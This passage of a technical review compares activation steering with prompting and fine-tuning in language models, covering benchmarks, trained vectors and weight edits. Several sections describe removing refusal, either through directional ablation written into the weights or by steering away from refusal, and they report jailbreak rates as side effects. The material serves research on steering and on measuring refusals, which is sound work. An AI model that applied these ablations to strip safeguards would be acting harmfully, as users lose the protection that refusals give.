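The vector z gives the direction, and w and b determine the strength. If h · w + b is −2 at some token, the method adds nothing, and if it is 3, the method adds 3αz. The method jointly learns the vector and this condition for steering each token. In the strongest version, A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte trained z, w and b at every layer to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the prompt produced.

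A-PSR scored 0.871 on AxBench's smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one, outperforming prompting on both. The improvement came from answers that expressed the concept more clearly, but the smaller model's answers also became noticeably less relevant.

Most of the gain over a difference of means did not depend on varying the strength, so training the vector evidently matters a great deal. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained a constant vector at every layer to imitate the prompt, it scored 0.783 and 1.053. In the larger model, even a constant vector trained at a single layer scored 0.903, compared with 0.322 for the difference of means at the same layer.

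IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or number of sections. With a version of A-PSR trained to make the right answers likely, four models followed between 61 and 72 per cent of the format instructions. Prompting again did better, in three of the four models. Part of this gap is inherent to steering, because a vector for "use sections" does not specify how many sections to use.

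Using a prompt and a vector together gave the best results on IFEval. Prompting alone scored between 62 and 86 per cent, and adding a trained vector at one layer raised this to between 83 and 93 per cent, though the text became less coherent in three of the models. A developer who already has a prompt may therefore gain more by adding a vector than by using either alone.

### A trained shift and LoRA

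In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared a trained vector with LoRA. Their shift adapter learns one vector per layer and adds it at a fixed strength at every token of every input. They trained one adapter and one LoRA for each of the 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B, and tried several learning rates for both.

| Method | Score | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Concepts with a score above zero |
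|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.914 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 446 of 500 |
| Trained shift | 0.867 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 435 of 500 |
| Difference of means, every layer | 0.207 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 132 of 500 |

The trained shift scored about 5 per cent lower than LoRA. The gap is small but probably real, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.021 to 0.072. Most of the gap came from relevance. The difference-of-means vector rarely introduced the concept, and doubling its strength made the text incoherent and cut the score to 0.017.

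These scores are not comparable with those on the AxBench leaderboard, even though 0.867 is close to A-PSR's 0.871, because Gröger and colleagues judged answers of 64 tokens rather than 128 and used different requests. LoRA scored 0.641 in the original benchmark and 0.914 in theirs, which shows how much such choices matter, though better training probably accounts for some of the rise. Their comparison also has no prompting baseline.

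The result still narrows down why steering performed poorly in 2025. Using the same vector for every input can express these concepts nearly as well as LoRA can, but subtracting two averages is a poor way to find that vector.

### Choosing features and neurons better

Sparse autoencoder features may also have done badly because researchers picked the wrong ones. In AxBench, a language model labeled each feature based on texts that activated it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used the tags that users attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched the tag "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches from each site after filtering out rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output.

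At several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting. The steered outputs expressed the concepts about as clearly as the prompted ones.

This comparison is uneven because the LoRA score came from different concepts, and prompting did better on the Stack Exchange tags too, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best-matched pairs of features and tags, whereas a developer usually starts with a behaviour and has to use whatever features exist for it. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

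Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered models without a trained dictionary. A neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is, so that vector can serve as a steering vector. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons based on what activated them and what they contributed to the output. In open models, steering with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

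If that holds for refusals and tool calls, a developer could look for a suitable vector without labelled examples. But the neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data at detecting harmful text, so a developer who wants to steer only on certain requests would still want such a classifier.

### SteerScope and the price of a stronger effect

AxBench scores methods on relevance and fluency but does not check whether steering makes the model worse at mathematics or easier to trick. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduce SteerScope, a benchmark that covers far more of these effects. They tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, again with 500 concepts. Nineteen of the methods act on activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

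SteerScope has 15 measures. One is how clearly the concept appears. Eleven cover side effects on relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. The last three cover whether the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples it needs and how much it depends on which examples the developer uses.

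To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues express each loss as a share of the measure's full range and average the eleven results:

side effect = average of (loss caused by steering ÷ range of the measure)

If relevance falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on a scale of 0 to 2, the loss is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2. If the success rate of jailbreaks rises from 5 to 15 per cent, the loss is 0.1. If the other nine measures don't change, the combined side effect is (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 11, or about 0.03. Improvements count as negative losses, so a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another.

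Side effects generally grew as the model expressed the concept more strongly. At the strength with the best AxBench-style score, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one. The combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning an average loss of 11 and 12 per cent of each measure's range. Trained methods generally balanced concept expression and side effects better than methods that computed a direction from averages or picked an existing feature.

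None of the 19 activation methods had a larger effect than prompting without also having larger side effects. A-PSR's lead on AxBench therefore came with larger side effects, which AxBench mostly does not measure. A developer who needs a very strong effect may still choose an activation method and accept the extra damage.

The conclusion depends a little on which side effects a developer cares about. Yang and colleagues recalculated the average with a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8 per cent of them, no other method, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the figure dropped to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger one, so another method can be better for a developer who cares about only a few side effects.

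Averaging can also hide a serious fault. If steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 5 to 60 per cent and changed nothing else, the combined side effect would be only 0.05. In the larger model, the methods tended to rank similarly on most measures, but their ranking on refusals of harmless requests had little or even negative correlation with most of the others. A developer who controls refusals therefore has to check that measure separately.

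Some of the damage SteerScope measures comes from the task itself. An answer about bread that has to mention a bridge will probably be less relevant than one that doesn't, whatever method the developer uses. The comparison with prompting is still fair because prompted answers have to mention the bridge too, but the side effects may differ in size for a behaviour that fits naturally into the answer. Weak steering sometimes improved general knowledge scores. Reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains, so they came from the vector's particular direction rather than from slightly disturbing the model.

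### The same comparison in other languages

Yang and colleagues built their methods with English examples and tested them on the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the gain in the AxBench-style score in the four other languages divided by the gain in English. The table shows six methods in the 2B model. It gives changes in the concept and relevance ratings in points on a 0-to-2 scale, with the English figure first.

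| Method | Concepts tested | Concept gain, English / other | Relevance loss, English / other | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 50 | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 50 | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 92% |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 13 | 1.17 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 68% |
| A-PSR | 50 | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 92% |
| Constant trained vector, one layer | 50 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 57% |
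| Difference of means, one layer | 50 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 46% |

A-PSR expressed the concept most clearly and retained as much of its benefit as LoRA did. Prompting had a smaller effect but reduced relevance far less. The difference-of-means vector expressed the concept equally well in every language but retained less than half of its benefit, because answers outside English became much less relevant and fluent. Measuring only concept expression would not have revealed this failure.

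Full fine-tuning scores poorly in the table, but its figures cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods, so one or two difficult concepts could have lowered them considerably. A fair comparison would use the same 13 concepts for every method.

Retention differed less in the 9B model, where the difference of means kept 88 per cent of its gain, LoRA 94 per cent and A-PSR 96 per cent. A-PSR also did much better relative to LoRA in that model. In English, its concept gain was 1.41 compared with LoRA's 0.82, with almost the same losses of relevance and fluency.

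The learned vector also needed fewer examples than LoRA. With 24 examples per concept, A-PSR raised the AxBench-style score by 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one, while LoRA raised it by 0.39 and 0.09. However, besides the examples, A-PSR learns from a written prompt that already produces the concept. Prompting needed no examples and raised the score by 0.79 and 1.06.

A well-trained vector can replace LoRA for adding a concept to a model's answers, and a good prompt can often replace both. The main limitation is that the evidence comes from two small models released in 2024. Prompting improved so much between the 2B and 9B models that its lead may be larger in current models. But neither benchmark includes a user who tries to talk the model out of its instructions, where a vector might work better than a prompt.

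### A concept in the text is not a decision

A method can do well on AxBench by expressing the target concept in every answer, because the benchmark has no requests where the concept should be left out. AxBench therefore doesn't measure whether a method applies the concept selectively, which is necessary for controlling refusals or tool calls.

Suppose a developer treated refusal as an AxBench concept and tested it only on harmful requests. One vector makes the model refuse 90 per cent of them, and so does another. If the first also causes refusals of 90 per cent of harmless requests and the second of 10 per cent, the sensitivity scores are:

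d′ = z(0.9) − z(0.9) = 0 for the first

d′ = z(0.9) − z(0.1) = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 for the second

The first model cannot tell the two kinds of request apart, while the second can do so very well. A benchmark without the harmless requests would give both models the same score. SteerScope measures jailbreaks and needless refusals, but only as side effects of steering towards unrelated concepts such as bridges, not with vectors meant to control either behaviour.

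The benchmarks may also underrate simple vectors for yes-or-no decisions. In Gemma 2 2B, difference-of-means vectors scored at most 0.30 out of 2 on AxBench. But when Cheng and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector for refusal to the same model, it refused all 100 harmless requests. Refusing is already an established behaviour in the model, unlike putting syntax errors or a bridge into a recipe, so a vector that points in roughly the right direction can trigger it.

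Prompting also has less of an advantage over steering in controlling a model's decisions. Steering beat prompting in most of Lee and colleagues' tests of refusal and in Hasanov and colleagues' test on mathematics problems, and it nearly matched prompting in Chen and colleagues' search test. These results do not reproduce AxBench's ranking, although the comparisons are smaller and the prompts may not have been the best available.

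The benchmarks' findings about training are more likely to carry over. A trained vector should produce a refusal or a tool call at least as reliably as a vector computed by averaging activations. But if a constant vector is trained only on examples of refusing, nothing in its training discourages refusals of harmless requests. The developer would also have to include requests the model should answer, and the vector would have to rely on whatever distinction the model already represents between the two kinds of request.

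### What a matched test would need

A benchmark for the decision to act or abstain would start with one model and one set of requests, each labelled by whether the model should act. It would use that set both to fine-tune the model and to build the steering method, including any classifier that decides when to steer. If either approach had extra labels, it would be unclear whether the method or the data explained the result.

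The requests the model should act on would have to resemble those it should abstain from. For refusals, PatchBench provides suitable harmless requests that are similar to harmful ones. A tool-call test could pair a question about today's exchange rate with one about what an exchange rate is. The test requests would also have to differ from the training requests in subject, wording and length, since both steering and fine-tuning can work well on familiar examples and fail on others.

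A fair comparison requires equal effort in tuning both methods. Steering needs a search over layers and strengths, and fine-tuning needs one over learning rates, training time and the mix of examples, with the final choices for both fixed on separate data. AxBench shows why this matters, since LoRA looked weaker than a trained vector in one set of experiments and slightly stronger in another.

Steering strength is adjustable, so a steered model has a curve of results, while a fine-tuned model usually has a single point. A fair comparison sets the strength so that both models wrongly refuse the same share of harmless requests, then counts how many harmful requests each refuses. SteerScope already uses curves of this kind for concepts and side effects. Comparing a cautious setting of one method with a permissive setting of the other would mostly measure the difference in caution between the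 two settings.

The test also has to be large enough. If the two methods were given different requests, each would need about 1,100 of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between correct rates of 75 and 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Giving both methods the same requests would reduce that number, because the researcher could compare their decisions on each request.

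The test should also include prompting and two other methods that need no steering vector: adding a constant to the score of the token that starts the action, and using a classifier to trigger a fixed reply. If either of these two does as well as steering, there is little reason to change the activations. The researcher should also check what the model does after it decides whether to act. An agent that calls a tool at the right time with the wrong arguments has still failed, and a model that abstains on some questions may have become worse at the ones it does answer.

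Existing comparisons meet only some of these conditions. *ASA* compared LoRA with steering on actual tool calls, but its LoRA model was weak and its steering method used extra labels. Luo and colleagues never added their direction to the activations, and studies of fine-tuning for abstention, such as KARL, generally do not include steering.

Dong and colleagues came closest to separating the two approaches. They used LoRA either to copy a steered model or to learn the correct decisions. Learning the correct decisions worked far better, but only on the kind of questions used in training, so it remains unclear which approach would work better in an agent that has to decide for itself when to act.

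## Fine-tuning that amounts to adding a vector

Steering and fine-tuning overlap. The smallest kind of LoRA adds a single direction to the activations, and developers can write some kinds of steering permanently into the weights. Researchers have also trained steering vectors much like weights, and some of these vectors worked as well as full fine-tuning.

### A weight change of rank one

At rank one, the two thin matrices that LoRA trains, B and A, shrink to a single column b and a single row aᵀ. For an input x, the output of the changed weight matrix is:

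(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a · x)b

A rank-one LoRA adds a fixed vector, b, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes it as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

Suppose that W leaves its input unchanged, b is (1, 2) and a is (−0.5, 1). For the input (2, 4), the strength a · x is −1 + 4 = 3, so the change adds (3, 6). The table compares this with adding (3, 6) to every input.

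| Input | Strength a · x | Output with the rank-one change | Output with the constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 3 | (5, 10) | (5, 10) |
| (4, 2) | 0 | (4, 2) | (7, 8) |
| (6, 2) | −1 | (5, 0) | (9, 8) |

If b were a refusal direction, the rank-one change would push the model towards refusal on one request, have no effect on another, and push it away from refusal on a third. The constant vector would push it towards refusal by the same amount on all three. A LoRA of rank 8 adds eight vectors, each with its own input-dependent strength.

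Some steering methods already have this form. AlphaSteer adds (w · h)r to an activation h, which is a rank-one change with the refusal vector r in place of b. Directional ablation subtracts (h · v̂)v̂, so it is a rank-one change too. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show how to write ablation into every matrix that adds to the residual stream:

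W′ = W − v̂v̂ᵀW

The edited model needs no extra computation at run time. A weight matrix can only multiply its input, so a constant vector has to be stored in a bias term instead, which many models lack.

*WAQS* (2026) extends the range of steering that can be folded into a model's weights. One way to steer is to push activations in the direction that raises a probe's score fastest. That direction is a constant vector for a linear probe, but it varies linearly with the activation for a quadratic one. Because the variation is linear, a developer can still fold the push into the weights exactly.

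### Where steering can match fine-tuning

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked where in a layer a shift in the activations can imitate a change in the weights. They use "steering" broadly, to include trained shifts that depend on the input.

Each layer contains attention followed by a feed-forward block. The last step of that block multiplies an intermediate list of numbers, m, by a matrix W. If training changes W by ΔW and m by Δm, and both changes are small, the block's output changes by approximately:

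(ΔW)m + W(Δm)

A vector added after the block can supply both terms, but one added before it can supply only the second, because it can only change m.

Fine-tuning also changes attention, and much of attention's effect bypasses the feed-forward block through the residual stream. In a Llama model on a commonsense test, the feed-forward block accounted for only 40 to 70 per cent of the size of a layer's output. Adila and colleagues therefore recommend steering at the end of the layer, after the block's output is added to the residual stream.

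At that point, the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's is always a perfect steering vector. Adding it at every layer reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. But the difference varies from input to input, so steering is only useful if a simple rule can approximate it. Adila and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation was usually enough. Across their tasks and models, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters.

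Suppose a layer computes x + WF(x), where x comes from the residual stream and F is a fixed nonlinear step. They also found that neither method alone can change the two terms independently, because fine-tuning W changes only the second term and steering that multiplies the layer's output changes both together.

For example, let x be a single number, let F(x) be max(0, x) and let W be 1. The layer outputs 2 when x is 1 and −1 when x is −1. Suppose the task requires 3 and −2 instead. Increasing W to 2 gives the 3, but the other output stays at −1 because F(−1) is zero. Keeping W at 1 and doubling the layer's output gives the −2 but turns the other output into 4. Setting W to 0.5 and then doubling the output gives both required values.

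This limit is less strict in a real model, where fine-tuning can also change F and the other layers. The theory explains why input-dependent steering can imitate fine-tuning, but it gives no reason to expect a constant vector to do the same.

### Constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Constant vectors have nevertheless matched fine-tuning in some experiments. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and added one trainable vector at the end of each layer. They trained these vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained all the weights of the same model in the same way. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

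| Model | Untrained | Trained vectors | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |

The vectors did about as well as full training in six of the seven models. In the seventh, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they achieved only about 70 per cent of the gain from full training. For Qwen2.5-14B, the vectors contained 245,000 numbers, compared with the model's 14.7 billion weights.

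Some of the gain may come from format, since the reward counted only answers inside a particular template. An untrained model that solved a problem but ignored the template would have needed to learn little else. The experiment shows that vectors can match one full training procedure, but that procedure may not have been a strong comparison. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7 per cent with the vectors and 77.3 per cent after Sinii and colleagues' full training, while other trained versions they list scored between 78.2 and 88.1 per cent.

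Meral and colleagues found a similar result in diffusion transformers, which generate images or video by gradually removing noise. They took eight public models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, for instance to render text correctly or to make pictures that people prefer. They froze the original version of each model and trained vectors to make its output match the improved version's. The vectors differed between layers and stages of generation but were the same for every prompt.

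These vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 per cent of the improvement in six image models. In two video models, they recovered 89.8 and 111.9 per cent, so one steered model scored higher than the fine-tuned model it was trained to imitate. The vectors also reproduced side effects. One image model lost almost half of its colour variation during reinforcement learning, and adding the vector to the original model caused about the same loss.

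In two further experiments on an image model, Meral and colleagues trained the vectors directly on the reward. These vectors gained 104.6 per cent as much as the public model for rendering words and 103.6 per cent as much as the public model for making pleasing pictures.

One constant vector can help a model write a different phrase in each picture, even though the vector contains no information about the phrase, which the frozen model has to supply. Part of the explanation is that image tokens attend to both text and image tokens, so the same vector can affect them by different amounts. If the vector shifts the value of every text token by δ and the attention weights do not change, an image token that gives 90 per cent of its attention to the text receives 0.9δ, while one that gives it 20 per cent receives 0.2δ. When Meral and colleagues made the image tokens use the unsteered text values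 and keys instead, only 20.5 per cent of the gain in rendering words remained. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept 26.4 per cent of its gain in the same test, so both methods seem to work largely by changing the text values and keys that the image tokens use.

A constant vector can do more than move a threshold, because later layers can turn the same addition into different effects on different inputs. Training can find vectors that exploit this, provided the frozen model already makes the necessary distinctions.

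The vectors were less successful when the model had to learn something new. Meral and colleagues used DreamBooth, a supervised method for teaching an image model to draw a particular subject from a few pictures, to teach a model six fictional people it could not draw before. They then trained constant vectors to imitate the resulting model. The vectors recovered only 68 to 83 per cent of the gain in likeness. A LoRA with the same number of trained values recovered more, though a LoRA of that size had shown no clear advantage over the vectors after reinforcement learning.

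A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly made the models use abilities they already had, whereas DreamBooth had to teach the model a new face. Most chat models can already refuse and call tools, so these behaviors are good candidates for trained vectors. Learning which requests a new policy forbids may instead require new information, as learning a face does.

### Extracted vectors and trained vectors

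Most steering vectors for refusal, tool calls and abstention are computed as a difference of means, without training. Sinii and colleagues' method is fine-tuning with very few trainable parameters. Its success shows that adding a constant vector can be enough, but not that a difference of means will give the right vector.

Meral and colleagues tested this difference directly. They trained vectors and also computed the average difference between the activations of each improved model and its original. The table shows how much of the improvement each kind of vector recovered.

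| Model | What reinforcement learning improved | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | Human preference, without a penalty for drifting from the original | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Rendering words | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Combining objects correctly | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
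| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference, another measure | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

For human preference in SD3.5-M, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Lengthening them to match the trained vectors raised the recovered share from 61 to about 79 per cent. For rendering words, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction, so no steering strength could have fixed them. When Meral and colleagues removed that direction from the trained vectors, what remained still produced 96 per cent of the trained vectors' gain.

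To compute the averaged vectors, Meral and colleagues could compare each model with a version that already had the desired improvement. A developer who uses steering instead of fine-tuning has no such version and must rely on contrasting prompts.

Some methods extract the direction and train only the strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use:

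h′ = h + (c · h + k)d

They found the direction d with a probe, then trained c and k on ten examples of the desired output. On each of 11 tasks, such as refusing toxic requests or translating, they compared this method with steering at a fixed strength. They repeated both procedures with random directions. The table gives the average success rate across tasks.

| Direction and strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
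|---|---|---|
| Extracted direction, fixed strength | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Random direction, fixed strength | 32.0% | 24.7% |
| Extracted direction, trained strength | 86.5% | 83.6% |
| Random direction, trained strength | 72.4% | 63.1% |

Training the strength made even random directions fairly effective. In Qwen, a random direction with a trained strength beat an extracted direction with a fixed one. A random-vector control for such methods therefore has to train the random vector's strength too, so that the benefit of the direction can be separated from the benefit of training.

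Input-dependent strength helped more on some tasks than on others. Averaged over four models, steering towards refusal succeeded 94.5 per cent of the time with a trained strength and 95.0 per cent with a fixed one. Steering away from refusal succeeded 80 per cent of the time with a trained strength, up from 62 per cent with a fixed one. Each model had only 50 test prompts per task, so small differences mean little, but the gain in steering away from refusal is large.

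Hsu and colleagues' method also beat a rank-one LoRA in three of four models, averaged over the ten tasks in that comparison. All the methods had the same ten example outputs, but the extracted directions also used up to 200 labelled prompts that LoRA did not. The result is most relevant to developers who can easily get many labels but have very few examples of good answers.

A trained direction can control a behaviour without representing it in any simple way. Hsu and colleagues used each direction to detect the concept behind its task, such as toxic requests. Averaged over the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, detection was 96.1 per cent accurate with the extracted directions, 70.6 per cent with LoRA's directions and 66.4 per cent with random directions. Hewitt's vector, which produced four different behaviours at four strengths, is a more extreme case of the same problem. A developer who wants to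 monitor a decision as well as control it has a reason to prefer an extracted direction.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without a training loop. Before the edit, Qwen often repeated the same few lines until it ran out of space. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

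Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can edit weights directly by reasoning about what they compute. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of steering with an input-dependent strength. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) works through the algebra.

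Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one version that made progress and one that looped. It took the difference of means between their activations and scaled it to a length of one, which gave a loop direction, u. It then edited the last matrix of the feed-forward block in layers 15 and 19. Each column wⱼ of that matrix is a vector that the block adds to the residual stream, multiplied by a number hⱼ that depends on the input. Astra changed 64 columns in each layer as follows:

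wⱼ′ = wⱼ − 6(u · wⱼ)u

The edit subtracts (u · wⱼ)u six times from each edited column, which reverses the column's component along the loop direction u and makes it five times as large. Subtracting it once would remove the component, as in ablation. Each edited column changes only along u, so the edit adds (v · h)u to the residual stream, where vⱼ is −6(u · wⱼ) for edited columns and 0 for the rest. This is the rank-one formula with v in place of a and u in place of b.

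The direction mattered, since a random one raised accuracy on training problems only from about 9 to 12.5 per cent. Removing the component along u from every column in the two layers raised accuracy to 33 per cent, and the final edit raised it to 55 per cent. Astra found the direction in about 15 minutes but took about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. Extracting a vector may therefore be a small part of the work of steering.

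Barry replaced the eight-hour search with a standard optimisation problem that took about a minute to solve each time. The goal is to find strengths that push looping tokens away from u while hardly moving productive ones, and to change as few columns as possible. In Barry's tests, this edit scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 per cent for Astra's, and changed about an eighth as many weights. Fitting the strengths requires tokens labelled as looping or productive, so it is again a small amount of training.

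The loops can also be stopped without input-dependent strength. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes an edit to four columns in the first three layers, which gradient descent found in nine minutes. A column adds its contents multiplied by one input number, so if that number hardly varies, changing the column adds almost the same vector every time. This edit did add a nearly constant vector. In looping text, the alignment with Astra's loop direction at layer 15 was 0.214 without an edit, 0.206 with this edit, and 0.065 with Astra's, so the two edits evidently stop the loops in different ways.

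Both edits removed an obstacle that kept the model from using what it had already learned. Astra could not meaningfully improve the math performance of Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. As with the fictional faces, moving activations along a direction helped little when the model lacked the ability.

### Whether later fine-tuning undoes a steered change

Once steering is part of the weights, later training can alter it. Glass and colleagues tested this by ablating refusal in the weights of five chat models, then training all the weights on ordinary data with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where a model of human preferences provided the reward. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

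| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised training | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

They measured how much of the edit's effect survived by dividing the remaining drop in refusals by the original drop. For Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training, this is (96 − 51) ÷ (96 − 1), or 47 per cent. On average, 31 per cent of the effect survived supervised training and 98 per cent survived reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data, so these results do not show that the training method caused the difference.

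Only about 0.1 per cent of the supervised examples contained a refusal, yet refusal returned strongly. Training undid at most 0.79 per cent of the edit's change to the weights in any run, so the models must have started to refuse in some other way. Glass and colleagues suspect that the old refusal direction no longer controls these refusals, but they did not test this. Checking that the edit is still in the weights therefore does not confirm that the steered behaviour has survived.

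Amplifying a direction for brevity also shortened the models' answers, from an average of 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After supervised training, the average rose only to 68.6. This effect lasted better than the refusal edit, probably because the training data contained few examples that encouraged long answers. An edit that made a model more cautious might fade as the refusal edit did if later training rewarded the model for answering.

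This weakness may not be specific to steering, because further training can also weaken behaviours learned by fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues did not include a model trained to stop refusing, so their results do not show which kind of change lasts longer. Steering at run time avoids part of the problem, since a developer can compute a new vector after each round of training.

### Combining vectors with weight training

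Adila and colleagues' theory suggests that training weights and activation adapters together should work better than training either alone. Their first attempt barely helped, because the weights and adapters learned nearly the same directions early in training. When they constrained the two sets of directions to be perpendicular, joint training beat the best result from either method alone by up to 3.8 per cent. These were general tasks, so the gain may not apply to decisions about refusing or calling tools.

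Developers can also convert a weight change into vectors, as *First-Order Steering* (2026) does with an approximation that holds for small changes. In principle, a developer could then apply the vectors as an adjustable intervention, but would still have to train the model once to get them.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* changes the model's weights instead of adding a vector to its activations. The method fine-tunes a model twice on small datasets, once to encourage a behaviour and once to encourage its opposite. It then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other and adds a multiple of the difference to the original weights. The developer can still adjust the strength of the behaviour by changing the multiple, but only after both training runs. In tests on sycophancy and other behaviours, the effect often carried over to unfamiliar prompts better than that of activation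 steering before general ability declined.
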